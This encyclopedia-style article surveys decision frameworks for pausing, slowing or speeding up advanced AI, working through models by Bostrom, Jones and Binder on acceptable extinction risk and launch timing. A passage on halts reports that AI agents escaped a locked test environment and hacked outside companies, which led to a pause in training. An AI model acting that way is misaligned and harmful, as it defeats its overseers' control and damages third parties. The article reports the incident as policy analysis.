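# Pausing, slowing or speeding up a risky technology: decision frameworks and their use for advanced AI

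## The choice and the parts of a decision framework

Decision frameworks for risky technologies are methods for comparing a society's options when a powerful new technology could do great good or great harm. The society can ban the technology, pause it, slow it, let it proceed or speed it up. Economists, philosophers and policy researchers have built frameworks that rank these options, including mathematical models and simple rules for when to stop. Most recent frameworks concern artificial intelligence (AI), and they draw on older work about environmental catastrophes and medical decisions.

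The decision concerns the timing of a technological transition, the passage from a world without a transformative technology to one shaped by it. Geels, in *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes*, uses the term to include changes in user practices, regulation, industrial networks, infrastructure and culture, as well as in the technology itself. Once laws and supply chains depend on a technology, a formal ban cannot easily undo that dependence.

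### Why the course is hard to choose

The gains and the harms can both be very large. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) write that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive abilities, could plausibly raise economic growth rates by several orders of magnitude and lengthen human life. They also think the accompanying risk of human extinction may not be very small, and that risk would fall on everyone, including people who had never heard of the technology.

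Some mistakes can't be undone, which the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model in *Technology Speed Limits* by assuming that the level of the technology can rise or stay the same but never fall. A society that holds back can therefore still go ahead later, but it can't reverse course after going too far. Holding back also causes permanent losses, such as the deaths of patients whom a later cure would have saved.

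Evidence also tends to come late. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) traces the history of 14 hazards, including asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that thinned the ozone layer. The first clear warning about asbestos dates from 1898, and a comparable one about CFCs from 1974. Both were useful products, and decades passed between first exposure and visible damage. By the time anyone could see the harm, much more was already on its way. The agency adds that action is delayed for a political reason, because prevention has definite costs that soon fall on identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and fall later. But its cases are all hazards that turned out to be real, so they cannot show how often an early warning is a false alarm.

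### The options

Six courses are worth keeping apart, because people often use the word "pause" for several of them.

- A permanent ban forbids the technology with no plan to lift the prohibition. Real proposals are sometimes less final than they look. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a global AI ban, want a treaty of unlimited duration and yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.
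- A pause with an end date halts the advance of capabilities for a fixed time. The United States and China could, for instance, agree to suspend large AI training runs for a set number of months.
- A conditional pause starts only when a stated warning sign or capability appears. Some AI companies have written such clauses into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to pause development and deployment on finding a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The evaluation scores the promise at only 25 percent, partly because no clear threshold makes the decision to pause unambiguous.
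- Slower development lets capabilities keep rising, but at a lower rate. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a speed limit: a cap on how far a technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator moves as evidence comes in.
- Full speed is the path that developers follow if nobody intervenes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines it for an AI company as its usual division of computing power with no regulation.
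- Deliberate acceleration brings the technology forward from the date it would otherwise have reached. Bostrom's models allow for this by letting the decision-maker shorten the period before highly capable AI exists.

"Pacing" means deliberately slowing or pausing a technology's development to control when it reaches given capability levels. A pacing rule can set a condition for starting the slowdown or pause, for ending it, or both. The developer's promise above sets both, since the halt begins when a risk appears and lasts until protective methods catch up. If nobody can ever meet the condition for restarting, the pause is in practice a ban.

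A conditional rule can also slow one part of a technology and speed up others. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy think tank, proposed that regulators set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to shift staff and computing power from that research to safety work and to spreading the use of existing AI.

### What stops in a pause

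A halt on AI could cover at least four activities. Research finds better methods. Training applies those methods, with large amounts of computing power, to produce a new model. Deployment releases the model to people outside the laboratory, and use is every run of the model after that.

Most AI pause proposals target the early stages. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of 2026 proposals from a nonprofit research group, includes a temporary pause during which companies would stop training and devote all their computing power to serving customers with existing models. The group concedes that companies could still make some progress, because they could stockpile data for later training and their human staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Gan considers a variant in which the computing power freed by the pause goes to safety research instead.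 This is harder to police because an inspector must not only confirm that no computing power is used to train or improve models, but also tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and the AI Futures Project expects most projects to be a mixture of the two.

Halts have already affected both the training and the use of AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* recounts that a month earlier the US Commerce Department had made Anthropic suspend its most capable models, and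 that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Because this halt applied to use, customers immediately lost the benefits of those models.

Bostrom separates the time until a system is technically ready from any further delay before its release at scale. During that further delay, researchers can test the system before the public has it. The stage at which a delay occurs therefore affects what people can learn while they wait and which danger they avoid. Existing systems carry one danger (state hazard), and each advance to a stronger system adds another (step hazard).

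### The parts of a framework

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. The rows are the available acts, the columns are the states of the world that the chooser cannot control, and each cell holds the outcome of one act in one state. The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates this with someone deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. To decide, the chooser also needs a way to value the outcomes and a rule that uses those values to rank the acts.

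A patient choosing when to have risky surgery faces a decision with the same structure, except that it also involves timing. For example, a man may have an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of the belly. It may never cause him problems, but if it ruptures it will probably kill him. A surgeon can repair it before then, but the repair is sometimes fatal.

| Part | The patient | A society facing a new technology |
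|---|---|---|
| Options | Operate now; keep scanning and operate if the bulge grows; never operate | Ban, pause, conditional pause, slower development, full speed, acceleration |
| States of the world | Whether the artery would rupture; whether he would survive the operation | How dangerous the technology is; how well safety research works; what rivals will do |
| Outcomes | Successful repair; death in surgery; death from rupture; years lived untreated | Benefits early, late or never; catastrophe or none |
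| Measure of value | Years of life, perhaps adjusted for health | Welfare of people now alive, or of future people as well |
| Rule for ranking | Most expected years of life | Highest expected value, or the best worst case |
| Decision-maker | The patient, with a surgeon able to operate | A company, a government or a group of governments |

Doctors usually aim to repair an abdominal aortic aneurysm once the risk of rupture exceeds the risk of repair, according to the 2023 *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Incidence of Rupture, Repair, and Death*, which puts mortality after a rupture at about 80 percent. Current guidelines suggest surgery at a diameter of 5.5 centimetres for men and 5.0 for women, or sooner if the aneurysm grows fast. Just below 5.5 centimetres, fewer than 0.5 percent of aneurysms rupture in a year, according to the 2019 British study *Safety of Men With Small and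 Medium Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms Under Surveillance*, while about 1.4 percent of patients die in hospital after planned repair.

So waiting a year carries at most about a 0.4 percent chance of death from rupture (80 percent of 0.5 percent), while the operation carries an immediate 1.4 percent chance of death. Over one year, waiting is safer. At a steady 0.4 percent a year, the cumulative risk of waiting equals the risk of the operation after about three and a half years, and by then the man may still need the operation. The answer depends on how far ahead he looks and what he values. Someone who wants above all to see a grandchild born next month should wait, while someone who finds life with the aneurysm unbearable may reasonably choose to have the operation now.

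The two medical papers disagree about the threshold. The review describes the trials behind it as outdated and finds no robust evidence for 5.5 centimetres in men, while the British study finds no reason to change it. Because the papers share a framework and differ over the numbers in it, their disagreement is much easier to settle than one over what the operation is for.

The guideline is also a policy, meaning that it makes surgery depend on what the next scan shows instead of setting a date. Several frameworks for technology likewise rank policies, so the best course can be "go ahead if the tests come back clean, and otherwise keep working".

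Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery, but the analogy is a limited guide to a whole society's choice. A surgeon can estimate risks from the outcomes of thousands of earlier patients, whereas a society goes through a given transition once and has to estimate its risks by argument and judgement. Surgery also differs in that the patient consents to the risk, which falls mainly on him.

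The last row of the table is harder than it seems. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* describes an act as something the agent can directly control. Bostrom points out that nobody has that kind of control over the arrival of advanced AI. A leading company can use its head start to take extra precautions, but only until a competitor catches up. A government can bind the companies in its territory. An international prohibition reaches further but needs verification and enforcement. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat the regulator and the firm as separate players even within a single country. The firm may know more about the technology, and may capture an outsized share of the gains or escape part of the harm. A date that would suit a single all-powerful planner is therefore only a starting point for choosing a rule that a real government could apply.

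### Adding up risk over time

The aneurysm example compared a risk that builds up year by year with one that comes all at once. The standard tool for such comparisons is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

Hazards can be added over time, but adding probabilities in the same way overstates the risk. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts a year. The cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the later months matter only if the earlier ones passed safely. Over ten years the cumulative hazard is 1.2 and the probability is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70 percent, whereas adding the monthly chances would give an impossible 120 percent.

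In general, a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). The hazard need not be constant, since H is the total of the monthly hazards (or, in continuous time, the area under the hazard curve). Six months at 0.02 followed by six months at zero also gives 0.12, and so the same 11 percent. The formula also works in reverse, so a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.39. An analyst can therefore use H to compare a slow, safe path with a quick, dangerous one. For example, halving the hazard while doubling the time leaves H, and therefore the total risk, unchanged.

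The same arithmetic applies to the losses from waiting. Bostrom models ordinary mortality as a constant hazard of 1/40, or 0.025, a year for people with an average of 40 years left to live.

Discounting gives a benefit or harm less weight the further in the future it is. At 3 percent a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about three quarters as much as the same benefit today. Bostrom uses discounting only to represent pure impatience, because the mortality hazard already covers the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, and including that chance in the discount rate would count it twice.

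### Why advanced AI is the main case

In 2026 advanced AI became the main subject of this kind of analysis. Bostrom, Gan, and Koh and Sanguanmoo all published formal models that year, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models both joint pauses by rivals and solo pauses by a leader. Public calls for a slowdown came in the same months. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which requests tools for slowing development rather than a slowdown now, and the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

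Anyone who wants to rank the six options, for AI or for another technology, has to settle some further questions:

- Whose interests count, and how much risk do they justify?
- How long should a society wait before deploying a technology that is ready?
- When does a slower pace lower the total risk, and when does it raise it?
- Can a regulator promise a limit on danger and a limit on delay at the same time?
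- What can people learn about a technology before they commit to it?
- How should they choose when they cannot trust the probabilities?
- What is a pause worth if rivals can keep going?
- How did earlier moratoria begin, hold and end?
- Which current proposals for AI do the frameworks support, and what evidence would settle the rest?

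## Whose interests count and how much risk they justify

Every measure of value implies a highest acceptable risk, the chance of catastrophe at which going ahead and holding back are equally good. Two people who agree about how dangerous a technology is may still disagree about whether to launch it, because they count different people or value the gains differently. The deepest division is between the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and the impersonal view, which also counts people whose existence depends on the choice. In the models below, the highest acceptable risk ranges from about 1 percent to over 99 percent, and none of that variation comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

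### Life expectancy as the measure

Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is like having a dangerous heart operation when you will soon die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He therefore rejects some writers' comparison to Russian roulette, because it assumes a safe alternative that doesn't exist.

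Bostrom's simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's mortality at about 0.07 percent a year, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and life expectancy becomes 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is x, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

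The general version allows for the quality of life as well as its length. At a constant yearly mortality m, life expectancy is 1/m, and multiplying it by a quality weight q gives q/m. With 0 for life before the launch and 1 for life after it, launching is better when (1 − x) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0. This rearranges to:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

The table gives the highest acceptable risk when people would otherwise live another 40 years.

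| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 60-year row represents a future in which AI improves medicine but doesn't stop ageing. If quality of life stays the same, the highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/60, or a third. The 97 percent limit therefore depends on the 1,400-year life, though it is fairly robust to doubt about that figure. Someone who gives the 1,400-year life only a 10 percent chance, and otherwise expects no gain, would get an average of 176 years from a successful launch and could still accept a risk of 77 percent. At a 1 percent chance of the long life, the limit drops to 25 percent.

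It is much more sensitive to how people value distant years. The simple model treats a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, which suggests that an extra year is worth less to someone who already expects many.

Impatience has a larger effect. Bostrom's equations add the discount rate to both mortality rates. At 3 percent a year, life without the launch is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 discounted years, and life after a successful launch is worth about 33. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72 percent. Adding the mild aversion to gambling with lifespan that Bostrom takes from health economics lowers it to about 61 percent.

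### Growth against extinction

Economists more often measure a technology's benefits as consumption, the goods and services people can afford. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) models a planner who can use AI to raise economic growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Jones made up the extinction figure to illustrate the trade-off.

The planner should keep the AI running as long as the benefit of another year of growth outweighs a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Comparing the two requires putting a dollar value on life. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra goods. The planner should stop when the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate (10 percent) divided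 by the yearly extinction risk (1 percent).

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a curvature parameter, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before the planner stops. This takes 40 years, and the cumulative hazard of 0.4 gives a 33 percent chance of extinction. At γ = 2, welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. The planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer, having accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the extinction risk were 2 percent a year instead of 1, the planner would stop at a value of life of 5, which is below today's 6, and so would never switch the AI on at either curvature.

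In a second model Jones puts the whole extinction risk at the moment of adoption and lets AI do more than raise incomes. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and mortality is 1 percent a year. AI may halve that mortality, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. It may also produce a "singularity", which here means immediate infinite consumption. The planner's highest acceptable risks are:

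| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and halved mortality | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and halved mortality | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because the utility people get from consumption has a ceiling. At γ = 1 or below there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, and much of the economics literature uses values above 1. The ceiling on utility from consumption doesn't limit the value of longer lives. A fall in mortality and a rise in extinction risk both change people's chance of dying, so one can offset the other directly.

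The acceptable risks of 2 percent in Jones and 97 percent in Bostrom therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both models, added years of life are the main justification for taking large risks, and a planner with strongly diminishing returns to wealth would risk very little for wealth alone. Better evidence about whether AI will extend lives, by how much and how soon could close much of the gap.

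Even if a high level of risk is acceptable, reducing it can still be worth a lot of money. US policymakers value existing lives at around $10 million each, as Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Someone who counts only people now alive could consistently prefer a dangerous launch to no launch and also want to spend enormous sums on making it safer beforehand.

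### Counting everyone who might ever live

The impersonal view changes the calculation because the future could contain so many people. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

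Bostrom concludes from this argument that someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed in every realistic trade-off, although the argument seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, cutting the risk of never reaching it by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years, or 1 percent of that future. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million".

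The two views can rank the same options in opposite orders. Suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and that a century of safety research would cut that risk to 10 percent.

| Option | Extinction risk from AI | Average years for someone alive today | Expected share of humanity's long future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 20% | 1,120 | 80% |
| Launch in 100 years | 10% | 140 | Just under 90% |
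| Never launch | None | 40 | Little, if settling space requires the technology |

At today's mortality, only about 8 percent of people now alive would live to see the later launch, so on the person-affecting view the delay loses most of the benefit. On the impersonal view, other people take their places, and a century is a trivial fraction of a billion years. The two views agree about the permanent ban in the last row. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, so a permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe.

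One view concerned with people's interests gives no weight to the billions whom extinction would prevent from living. Its defenders reason that extinction doesn't make those people worse off, because they never exist. Bostrom adds that large policies change which people are born, for example by changing who conceives a child and when. A person born after a century-long pause usually can't claim that the pause made them worse off, because without it they wouldn't have been born.

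Bostrom already recognised in his 2003 paper that person-affecting utilitarians should lean towards faster development. If nobody now alive could live to see the era of advanced technology, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a disaster comparable with world poverty or disease. But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of a breakthrough in their lifetimes below about 1 percent, so they would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before the breakthrough.

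Giving the future more weight can favour either caution or risk-taking. When Jones cuts the discount rate so that later generations count almost fully, the acceptable risk of an AI that brings infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2. If the AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because every later generation gets the longer lives too. This result assumes that society must adopt the AI at once or lose its benefits for ever, whereas in *Astronomical Waste* a society that delays can still collect them later. Concern for future people is therefore a much stronger argument for a long delay than for a permanent refusal.

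### Who gains from an early launch

Even among people now alive, the best choice for one may be bad for another. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 5 years left would gain from it if the risk were below 80 percent (1 − 5/25), but someone with 60 years left would gain only if it were below 25 percent (1 − 60/80). The younger person is also more likely to live long enough to wait for a safer launch. Bostrom extends the point to people who are sick, poor or miserable, since they have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it works.

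Many frameworks for public policy give priority to the worse off, so that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone with a worse life. For advanced AI, this gives extra weight to people who want an early launch. Bostrom finds that this holds in poor countries too, even though their younger populations might seem better able to wait. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average years remaining is smaller, but people in the poorest countries still have fewer years left.

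The implications of giving priority to the worse off are less clear when lifespan counts as part of how well off someone is. Bostrom compares four ways of counting lifespan.

| Who counts as worse off | Who mainly gets extra weight | Pull on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| People with fewer years left | The old | Earlier |
| People who have lived fewer years | The young | Later |
| People whose whole lives will be shorter | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
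| People who may die before about 70 (the "full cup" view) | The young | Much later |

Bostrom rejects counting the years people have already lived when comparing their claims to a life-extending treatment. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose, it seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely from having lived less.

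On the full cup view, about 70 years of life fill a person like a cup, and further years add little. This weakens the case for haste. Most of the 1,400 years would lose their value. The old would have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose the decades that matter most. A 30-year-old who already expects to reach 70 would have almost no reason to accept any risk for a longer life. If the launch also made life twice as good, the highest risk worth accepting would be about 50 percent.

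Bostrom replies that people who find this view attractive are confusing old age with the pain, frailty and loneliness that now come with it, which successful AI is supposed to cure. Even under present conditions, old people often want very much to keep living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. That is good evidence against the idea that life stops being valuable at 70. It isn't evidence about whether a person's nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as their eightieth, and Bostrom assumes in his own models of diminishing value that it wouldn't be.

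### Objections and replies

A natural objection to the 97 percent figure is that no sane society would take such odds. Bostrom successfully defends the arithmetic by replying that the figure is only the level of risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, and that the simple model leaves out distribution and the diminishing value of extra years.

The objection becomes harder to answer because, in a footnote, Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. The formula then gives the same score to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and to a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people while the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the certain killing monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the gamble is worse, because the certain killing leaves survivors who can have descendants. Bostrom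 answers that actively killing people may be morally different from letting a technology proceed, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. These differences help explain why the killing seems repugnant, but they don't make the gamble any better. The objection still applies to anyone who thinks only expected life-years matter.

Jones acknowledges a similar gap in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where the planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and for them the acceptable risks would be lower.

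Existing people also want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom's analysis leaves out most of these wishes. He predicts that ordinary people, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question mad rather than offer even 1 percent. His prediction is a guess, but his criticism of the analysis doesn't depend on it.

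Bostrom suggests that wishes arising from love of family could roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchild's sake while a young man may want an earlier one for his father's. That seems fair for affection among people now alive, but no comparable wish for an earlier launch offsets the wish that humanity should continue. Bostrom concedes that this wish would need a separate analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, and writes that this work "might never get done".

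At a 3 percent discount rate, with no change in the quality of life, the highest acceptable risk was about 44 percent. By a rough calculation, it falls to about 28 percent for someone who values humanity's survival as much as the whole of their own remaining natural life. The objection that the framework omits this concern still holds even if only existing people count, because they are the ones who want humanity to survive.

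Häggström's other main objection is about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and Häggström thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which Häggström considers a bit much. Bostrom replies that patients can use an analysis of the trade-offs to make up their own minds, and that such an analysis can be useful whoever ought to decide. This answers the suggestion that the model must have a planner decide for the patient, but it doesn't provide the patient's consent. The surgery comparison can therefore support a claim about what would benefit people without giving anyone permission to act on it. A long pause also raises a problem of consent, since it would harm dying people who might have preferred the gamble.

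Häggström also accuses Bostrom of encouraging acceleration while leaving himself a convenient retreat, since he can answer critics by saying that the paper merely works out one moral view. But Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct, and presents it as one possible part of a more plausible mixture of views. The paper's conclusion also repeats that the analysis takes a person-affecting perspective, and states that it supports no particular policy on its own. Häggström's remaining complaint is that Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and put off the one that counts future generations, but this doesn't challenge the calculations.

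Two of the model's simplifications matter more. It scores every catastrophe as zero further years of life, which leaves out futures that people would consider worse than death, such as permanent enslavement. Including them would lower the acceptable risk. It also assumes mortality would stay constant if AI never arrived. Bostrom accepts that anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would justify a much longer wait, but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

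The choice between launching now and never launching is also artificial. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include such pauses and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found cases in which pausing was better than not pausing.

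## How long to wait before deploying

A society can also delay launching a risky technology until researchers have made it safer, rather than launching it now or never. Patients face the same choice when surgeons are getting better at an operation. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of dying in surgery, but the disease may kill them first. While a society waits, people die of illness and old age, and everyone remains exposed to dangers such as war and engineered pandemics. The best launch date depends mainly on how quickly the risk of launching falls compared with how quickly people die in the meantime.

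### The simplest timing rule

Binder published a minimal model of this trade-off in 2021. It needs three quantities:

- P is the chance that a launch at a given moment would end in catastrophe.
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers P.
- m is the background hazard, the chance per year of dying from something else first.

To benefit from a launch at time t, a person must live until then, which has probability e^(−mt), and the launch must succeed, which has probability 1 − P. The best date maximises the product of the two. Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of success at the rate r × P. It also has a cost of m × (1 − P), because anyone who dies while waiting loses their chance of a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, at r × P = m × (1 − P). This rearranges to:

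P = m/(m + r)

Suppose the mortality rate m is 2.5 percent a year, the figure Bostrom uses, and a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk.

| Rate at which the risk falls (r) | Risk at which to launch | Wait | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 55.6% | None | 50% |
| 5% a year | 33.3% | 8.1 years | 54% |
| 10% a year | 20.0% | 9.2 years | 64% |
| 20% a year | 11.1% | 7.5 years | 74% |
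| 100% a year | 2.4% | 3.0 years | 90% |

The wait is the time the risk takes to fall from 50 percent to the level in the second column. At 10 percent a year, this is ln(0.5/0.2)/0.1, or 9.2 years. Because r is a continuous rate, at 100 percent a year the risk falls by 63 percent each year.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, but the risk of catastrophe at launch is 50 percent in the slow case and 2.4 percent in the fast one. When the risk falls at a rate of 2 percent a year, waiting another year would lower it by about 1 percentage point, but the deaths in that year would be a loss equivalent to about 1.25 points. At 100 percent a year, safety work removes most of the risk within three years, so further waiting would bring little benefit. The longest wait, just over nine years, comes at a rate of about 8 percent a year.

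Binder wrote the rule for the survival of humanity, so m was originally the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI. If that chance is 0.1 percent and r is 10 percent, the launch should wait until the risk falls to about 1 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, that takes 39 years, compared with 9 years under the same rule for someone concerned with people now alive. Binder noticed that a new safety technique that cut the risk from 30 to 15 percent could prompt people who care only about their own lives to launch at once, although for humanity it would still be far too early.

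McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compares AI with other threats to humanity, such as future synthetic biology, which a superintelligence might help to control, and concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the others. Binder's rule shows that the comparison also has to include the rate of safety progress, because even a very high risk from AI is no reason to wait for a safer launch if waiting doesn't reduce that risk.

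The rule gives no value to the years people live before the launch and treats a successful launch as equally good whenever it comes. It also assumes that m and r stay constant and that nobody learns anything unexpected about the system. Bostrom's models relax most of these assumptions.

### Adding the value of the years before and after

Bostrom's formula for the best launch date is close to Binder's. It can be written as:

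P = x × (m + ρ)/(m + ρ + r)

Here ρ is the discount rate, and x is the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never. Without discounting, x is 97 percent, as in the simplest model. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the time to launch under the formula is when the risk is about 19 percent. Someone who would accept a 97 percent risk rather than never launch should therefore still wait if a much safer launch is coming.

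Bostrom's first set of results counts only expected years of life:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
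| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31.4 years corrects the 14.3 printed in the same cell in Bostrom's paper. A reader who recoded the model found the mistake, and the formula also gives 31.4.

Most of the waits are under ten years, but they change when the calculation also includes impatience, a better life after the launch and a dislike of gambling with one's lifespan. The next table adds these factors one at a time, assuming the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

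| What the calculation includes | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Adding a life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Adding mild risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how much better life is after a successful launch. It favors waiting because most of the gain from a successful launch lies centuries away, while the loss from a failed one is immediate. But an impatient person also wants a better life to begin soon. At a starting risk of 50 percent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after the launch is no better than before, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life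 is twice as good.

A better life after the launch can shorten the wait only up to a point. However good that life is, x cannot exceed 100 percent, so at a 3 percent discount rate the launch should still wait until the risk falls to about 34 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes more than three and a half years. Until then, people lose more by launching than by waiting another month, even if life afterwards would be vastly better, because they miss out on that life whether they die before the launch or in a failed one.

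With all three additions, Bostrom reports that if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 21 percent, whether it started at 50 or 99 percent. A society following the model would wait many years and then accept a roughly one-in-five chance of killing everyone. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, the launch would come sooner and carry a risk of 4.2 percent.

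The results are much less stable when safety progress is slow. For a starting risk of 80 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is 14 years without discounting and 76 years with a 3 percent discount rate. Doubling the quality of later life shortens the 76-year wait to 27 years. Bostrom's general finding that delays should be modest therefore depends on safety work being fairly productive.

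The best date is also only a little better than much later ones. The reader who corrected the table asked how long people would wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best date for people now alive is 8 months away and gives them 1,120 expected years each. Giving up a tenth of those years would allow a wait of 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 percent, compared with 19 percent at 8 months. The same sacrifice added at least four years to every wait in Bostrom's first set of results. These calculations leave out discounting, and the sacrifice achieves nothing if safety isn't improving. Still, they suggest that even modest concern for humanity's future could lengthen the wait from months to a decade.

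### Moving quickly and then pausing briefly

The models so far assume that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety progress is steady. In Bostrom's multiphase model, superintelligence still has to be developed. Safety progress changes speed once the system is technically ready, and the decision-maker chooses how long to pause before releasing it.

Before an advanced AI system exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have the system itself, they can probe it under controlled conditions, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", a burst of progress that fades as researchers run out of easier problems.

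| Time since the system became ready | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% |
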